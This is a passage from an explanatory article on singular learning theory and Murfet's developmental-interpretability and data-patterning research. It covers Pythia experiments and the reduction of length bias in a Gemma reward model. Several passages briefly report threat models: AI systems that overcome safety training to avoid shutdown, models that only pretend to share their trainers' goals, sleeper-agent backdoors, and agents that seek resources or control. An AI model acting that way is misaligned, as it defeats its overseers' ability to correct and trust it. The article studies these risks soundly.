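If SGD did behave like the posterior, the theory would predict a preference for solutions with low λ. But λ describes how tightly the data constrain the parameters, and people care about what the network does. Filan had Joar Skalse's 2023 LessWrong post *My criticism of singular learning theory* in mind when he raised this problem. If learning does move through solutions of increasing λ, he asked, what does that reveal about anything he cared about before hearing of the theory?

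The objection is a good one because the answer depends on how an architecture turns parameters into functions. The λ/n law implies good predictions from little data only if some low-λ solution fits the truth. As the earlier lookup table example shows, the general theory can't establish that the functions people want have a low λ.

Murfet answered that if someone knows two qualitatively different solutions to a problem and can estimate λ for each, the theory predicts which one will have the higher posterior probability, and an experiment can check whether SGD reaches the same one. He expected this to work best when the solutions are similar and either could be training's next step. For solutions far apart in parameter space, the outcome depends on the whole training path. Filan suggested that this amounts to a research programme to find which kinds of solution have a low λ, and Murfet agreed.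 This in effect concedes Skalse's point about the current theory, since people would have to do that work for each architecture.

Experiments have since given some reason for optimism that λ can agree with ordinary ideas of simplicity in real networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The settings that gave a lower λ also gave higher test accuracy, even when the training loss had fallen to zero for all of them. Among the second-layer attention heads that Wang and colleagues studied, those with a low λ tended to follow simple rules such as matching brackets, while those with a high λ had memorized many phrases. However, both results came from measuring networks during or after training, while Skalse's objection is about predicting what they will learn.

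### Pythia models

Later work moved to Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), the largest Pythia model in this work has 6.9 billion parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* shrinks Pythia models by several methods, such as storing each weight less precisely, and compares the results with estimates of λ. The two are closely related, in some cases linearly. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because the paper proves that for a certain way of encoding data with a model's help, the number of wasted bits depends on λ. Compression is a useful outside check, but it can't show whether λ tracks the formation of particular mechanisms.

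Ji and colleagues, at UCLA, tested that on Pythia-1B using strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to predict the next closing bracket. Without using SLT, they first identified the circuit of 26 components that does this, by disabling parts of the network and tracing the effects. Removing the circuit's signals that track open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random signals of the same size had little effect. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components in the model (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward layers) at all 154 checkpoints.

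Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which reflects how much the model's predictions shift, on average, when a component's weights change slightly. They measured a component's causal effect by how much disabling it altered the predictions. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, changes in a component's Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's causal effect with the median across all components. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend across the whole model, so it is weak evidence that geometry can show *which* component is forming a mechanism.

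A measure closer to λ did better on this point. It counts how many directions the data constrain, and its changes correlated at 0.40 with each component's own causal effect and only 0.13 with the median. But within the bracket circuit, the correlation with a component's own effect fell to 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grow in importance by becoming stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so the count hardly changes.

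The count also kept growing as the inverse temperature rose, by a factor of about four for every tenfold increase and faster at the top of the range. In theory, it should level off at λ. Where predictions stayed intact, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the count. The correction for higher-order effects, such as directions where the loss rises as x⁴, was typically about 0.03%. In this setting, SLT's estimate adds very little to the curvature measures researchers already had.

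At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated λ gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of disabling them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for brackets in the artificial strings and 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The size of this drop is uncertain because the natural-text figure rests on 177 brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. Rescaling the weights in another way changed the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. Agreement was weaker on natural text in both cases, but a result that depends this much on the choice of coordinates is hard to use for monitoring.

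The most awkward finding for earlier work is that SGLD moved far from the trained parameters, while the theory is about what happens close to them. With the settings that Ji and colleagues used to survey all the components, SGLD moved the weights by a median of 4.8 times their typical size. When they ran it on the whole final model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about what uniform guessing among all 50,304 tokens would give. Under the standard settings of a public SLT software library, the chains still ended far outside the region where predictions stay the same. With the smaller of two step sizes, most estimates of λ were negative, because SGLD had in effect trained the model further on the test strings. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to keep SGLD close to them, the data had almost no influence.

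The estimates from these distant samples still carried some information. Over the whole of training, they had a correlation of 0.46 with how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the local measures tracked. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02. So SGLD picked up the slow development of a skill but not its timing, which is needed to identify stages.

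The UCLA runs were short and used one narrow task, so they don't overturn the stages found in the three-million-parameter transformer. Hoogland and colleagues reported stable estimates for that transformer when the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough. But a stable estimate can still come from weights far from the trained ones. Measuring how far SGLD moved the transformer's weights, and how its predictions changed, would show whether the estimates describe the geometry the theory is about.

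## How training data might determine whether safety training holds

Murfet's interest in how networks acquire structure comes from a worry about safety training. Developers make language models behave well largely by training them further on selected data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, or answers that people have rated. A model could pass every test after this training and still keep its abilities but lose the good behaviour when it meets unfamiliar situations or is trained further.

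Nate Soares described this problem in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that an AI learns the same lessons about how to think from many different training tasks, because the same simple logic underlies them all. He compared this logic to arithmetic, where a system that has learned a few laws can handle cases it has never seen. Soares saw no comparable logic that would lead a system to the goals people want it to have. He therefore expected that once an AI's abilities extended far beyond its training data, its good behaviour would not extend with them.

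Murfet told Filan that this seemed to be the core technical problem of alignment, and he restated it as a claim about data. The claim has four steps, and he was more confident about some than others.

| Step | Murfet's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Patterns in the data largely determine the structures in a trained network | He believed this, because separate training runs produce similar representations, but said nobody knew quite how it worked |
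| Patterns that explain more of the data leave deeper structures | An open theoretical question, with some support from deep linear networks |
| Safety training adds shallower patterns | Plausible but unproven |
| When the data change, the shallower structures break first | "Maybe" |

Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, which supports the second step. But a network could learn something early and still lose it easily, so the order of learning doesn't show which structures will last. The third step is also open to doubt, because nearly everything people write reflects human preferences, so safety training might strengthen a deep pattern instead of adding a shallow one. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different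 assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision AI systems will have.

Murfet's version also leaves out part of Soares's argument. Soares expected a capable system to have a reason to overcome its safety training, since a system that people shut down can't achieve its goals. In Murfet's version the system needs no such motive, because the shallow structures fail when the data change. Making safety training survive such changes would solve the problem as Murfet states it, but a capable system might still find reasons to work around its training.

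### What developmental interpretability would have to deliver

To help with this problem, developmental interpretability would have to find the structures in a network and trace them to the data that produced them. Murfet thinks training a network is probably also the best way to discover what patterns the data contain. But this work would yield only a long list of circuits, and researchers would still need to measure which ones would survive a change in the data.

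λ does not provide that measure, because its value at a solution can itself change when the data do. Murfet hoped to develop further geometric quantities that researchers could estimate as each structure formed and that would indicate how robust it was. In 2024 his group understood the connection between data and stages of development best. He called the rest a "motivating story" without much support yet, and found it hard to say exactly how it would pay off for alignment.

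### Simple does not mean short

The theory could also help without anyone having to trace individual circuits. If researchers knew the inductive bias of training, they could predict what kinds of solution it tends to find. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had explored this question by analogy with computer programs, where the usual measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description. One worry was that a model that only pretends to share its trainers' goals might be simpler to describe than one that shares them. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that people were drawing overconfident conclusions from a bias that nobody had shown neural networks to have.

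Murfet thought both sides had a point. The analogy was a good reason to run experiments, as Hubinger had done with "sleeper agents", models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears. But it did not justify confidence about the result. In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Murfet challenged one assumption in the reasoning, that a Bayesian preference for simplicity is a preference for short descriptions.

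He used Turing machines, idealized computers that follow instructions written on a tape, and added randomness to them. Each instruction then becomes a parameter that can vary continuously, so a program has a λ. If the loss is locally a sum of squares, one for each instruction, λ is half the number of instructions, and simpler programs are roughly the shorter ones. This correspondence fails when a program can recover from errors.

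For example, suppose the loss grows as the square of the chance of failure. If a program has ten instructions and an error in any of them spoils the output, each instruction contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5. A longer program might have sixteen instructions but fail only if two errors occur. Its chance of failure then grows as the square of the error rate and its loss as the fourth power, so each instruction contributes 1/4 and λ is 4. If both programs fit the data equally well, the posterior increasingly favours the longer one as data accumulate. Murfet compared this to giving directions, where short ones are no use if one small slip makes them fail.

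Murfet later noticed a possible parallel in transformers, where "backup" attention heads take over when researchers disable certain other heads. Training may favour this redundancy for the same reason, though he stressed that this was speculation. He also wondered whether AI agents trained by trial and error might come to prefer solutions that leave room for mistakes, for instance by making their surroundings safer for themselves. His result weakens one argument that training will find deceptive solutions, but it doesn't show that such solutions are unlikely, because they could be error-tolerant too.

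Murfet and his student Will Troiani developed the theory of noisy programs in *Programs as Singularities* (2025). Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry around them, so the posterior can put more probability near one than near the other. Wang and Murfet build on the broader hypothesis that the posterior near a trained neural network reflects the network's internal structure. If that is wrong, measurements of the posterior may reveal little about a network's mechanisms.

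More recently, Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connected λ with description length after all. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that uses every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Troiani and Murfet constructed a program that generates data from a given statistical model, choosing the model's parameters more precisely as it runs. They proved that the probability it gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own Bayesian probability. Solomonoff induction can therefore encode n samples in at most the free energy, nL + λ log n, plus smaller terms. The λ log n term grows with the amount of data, while the length of the model's description affects only a constant. This is only an upper bound, because some other program might describe the data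 much more briefly. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so it doesn't establish which solutions neural network training tends to produce.

### From reading structure to shaping it

Since the interview, Murfet's group has moved from watching structures form to trying to control which ones form. Its main tool is the susceptibility, which describes how a measured property of a neural network responds to a small change in the training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field.

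Let φ be a property that has a value at every parameter setting, such as the extra loss from changing one attention head's weights. Its susceptibility to a training sample z is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on z, L is the average loss over all the data, and Cov is the covariance over the posterior. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two settings. At one of them φ = 1 and the loss on z is 0.1 below average. At the other φ = 3 and the loss on z is 0.1 above average. The covariance is 0.1, so χ = −0.1. Giving z more weight in the data shifts the posterior towards the first setting, which handles z better, and the average of φ falls.

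Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without retraining the network, using SGLD samples around the existing one. With several properties and many training samples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ. If dh is a small change in the samples' weights and dμ is the resulting change in the properties' posterior averages, then, up to a constant factor, dμ = χ dh. Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation:

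dh = χ†dμ.

Here dμ is the change they want and dh is the change in the data that should produce it. χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, or comes as close as possible. For example, if one property has susceptibilities of −3 and 4 to two samples, the smallest change that raises it by 1 is to shift their weights by −0.12 and +0.16. Wang and Murfet call this method patterning.

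Susceptibilities come close to the measure of robustness that Murfet wanted in 2024, since they show which of a model's properties respond to which data. But they predict the effects of very small changes in the data, and the shift from training to use may be large.

### Promoting and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the three-million-parameter transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages. They measured how each of its 16 attention heads responded to individual tokens. The second-largest pattern in these measurements linked the induction heads to repeated sequences in the text. They then trained four new models at each of four settings, giving the tokens most strongly associated with this pattern zero, one, two or four times their normal weight.

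With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With double or quadruple weight, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models typically had one induction head and sometimes two at normal weight, and often had three at quadruple weight. Suppressing the repeated sequences also affected how the models responded to word endings, numbers and some punctuation.

This supports the first step of Murfet's argument, but it is not very surprising, because a network is unlikely to develop heads that continue repeated sequences if it is never trained to predict them. Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with a simple rule that picks out repeated sequences. Collecting the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

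### Choosing between two rules

Their other experiment is a better test, because the right change to the data was far from obvious. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as ")(". A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, since only a model that counts accepts them.

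Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory predicts that the posterior will put more probability on the rule with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They found two recognizable types and trained 100 new models on each of three datasets.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
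|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses | Raise λ for nesting | 0.004 |
| More strings whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two | Raise λ for counting | 0.497 |

With the first modified dataset, λ rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting, as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. Someone choosing examples by intuition might have expected near-misses to teach a model to check the nesting more carefully instead. The second dataset also shifted the models in the intended direction, but λ did not change as planned. It fell for both rules, and much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that they changed the data too much for a method that assumes small changes.

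The experiment tests more of Murfet's argument than the induction-head experiment does. The added examples had the same correct answer under both rules, yet they changed how the models behaved on strings unlike any in training. The experiment also showed that a change chosen with the posterior in mind could influence ordinary training. But neither rule was a safety behaviour added to a model that already had other abilities, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether such additions are shallow.

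### Correcting a reward model

The next test used a problem that developers face in practice. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, tend to give higher scores to long answers and elaborate formatting. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in Google's Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters. They trained it on 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

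The researchers measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of comparisons between correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in the Easy comparisons and incorrect in the Hard ones. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then calculated weights for the pairs that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, and trained the model again with those weights. A second version set a separate target for each difficulty level in five subject areas, fifteen in all. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

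| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, while the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features while the model runs, had gained up to 13.2 points on a different reward model without any retraining. The researchers also tried weights based only on the difference in length between the two answers. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Patterning evidently did more than penalize length, although a better-tuned length rule might have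 come closer to its results.

The three-target version had a serious side effect on RM-Bench questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer these questions. When the correct answer was also the longer or more formatted one, the model's accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected one was a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs little weight on average, and 27% of them had negative weights. The researchers implemented negative weights by swapping the labels, so the model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Restoring all 2,112 weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on the Hard comparisons.

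This episode is evidence that patterning is useful in practice, because the weights helped the researchers find the cause of a fault and fix most of it. It also shows that fixing one fault can easily create another. The fifteen-target version largely avoided the problem with harmless questions but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

The same weights also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2, improving results on the Hard comparisons by 16.0 points for the two-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion one. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

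The benchmark results call for some caution because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Collecting more data can also achieve far more. A reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, reached 93.5% on the Hard comparisons.

The success is stronger evidence for the method than for SLT. The changes to the weights were far too large for the theory to guarantee their effect, and 5.3% of the weights in the three-target version were negative. Retraining showed that the weights worked, regardless of the quality of the SGLD samples, but it didn't show that they worked because of the posterior. The researchers did not compare the method with ordinary influence functions on the same training pairs, which would help settle this.

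The study is also relevant to the part of Murfet's argument about deep and shallow patterns. In public preference datasets, the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time, yet reward models trained on such data learn to strongly associate length with quality. So a pattern can strongly influence a model even if it explains little of the data. Researchers would need a better measure of depth than how often a pattern holds.

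### From style to safety

Wang and Murfet hope to use patterning against more dangerous faults by raising λ for the solutions people don't want. In their example, an agent rewarded for finding cheese that is usually in a corner may learn to go to the corner because that policy is simpler, even if it earns less reward. Data that made the corner policy more complex could push training towards the intended one. They suggest that a similar preference for simplicity could lead AI systems to seek resources or control, since these are useful in many environments.

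Nobody in this line of work has tested whether safety training is the first thing to break. A direct test would use the measured structure of a safety-trained model to predict which behaviours would survive further training on other data, then carry out that training and check the predictions. In the patterning experiments, the researchers changed the data and trained new models, but did not follow those models through a later change in the data.

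People would also have to specify what they want. Style bias is unusually easy to isolate because a benchmark can vary an answer's style without changing its substance. Flattery and attempts to game the reward are harder to separate from good work. For honesty, Wang and Murfet suggest requiring that no component of a model respond to patterns of deception in the data. That rule would need refinement, since a model must recognize deception to warn someone about a scam.
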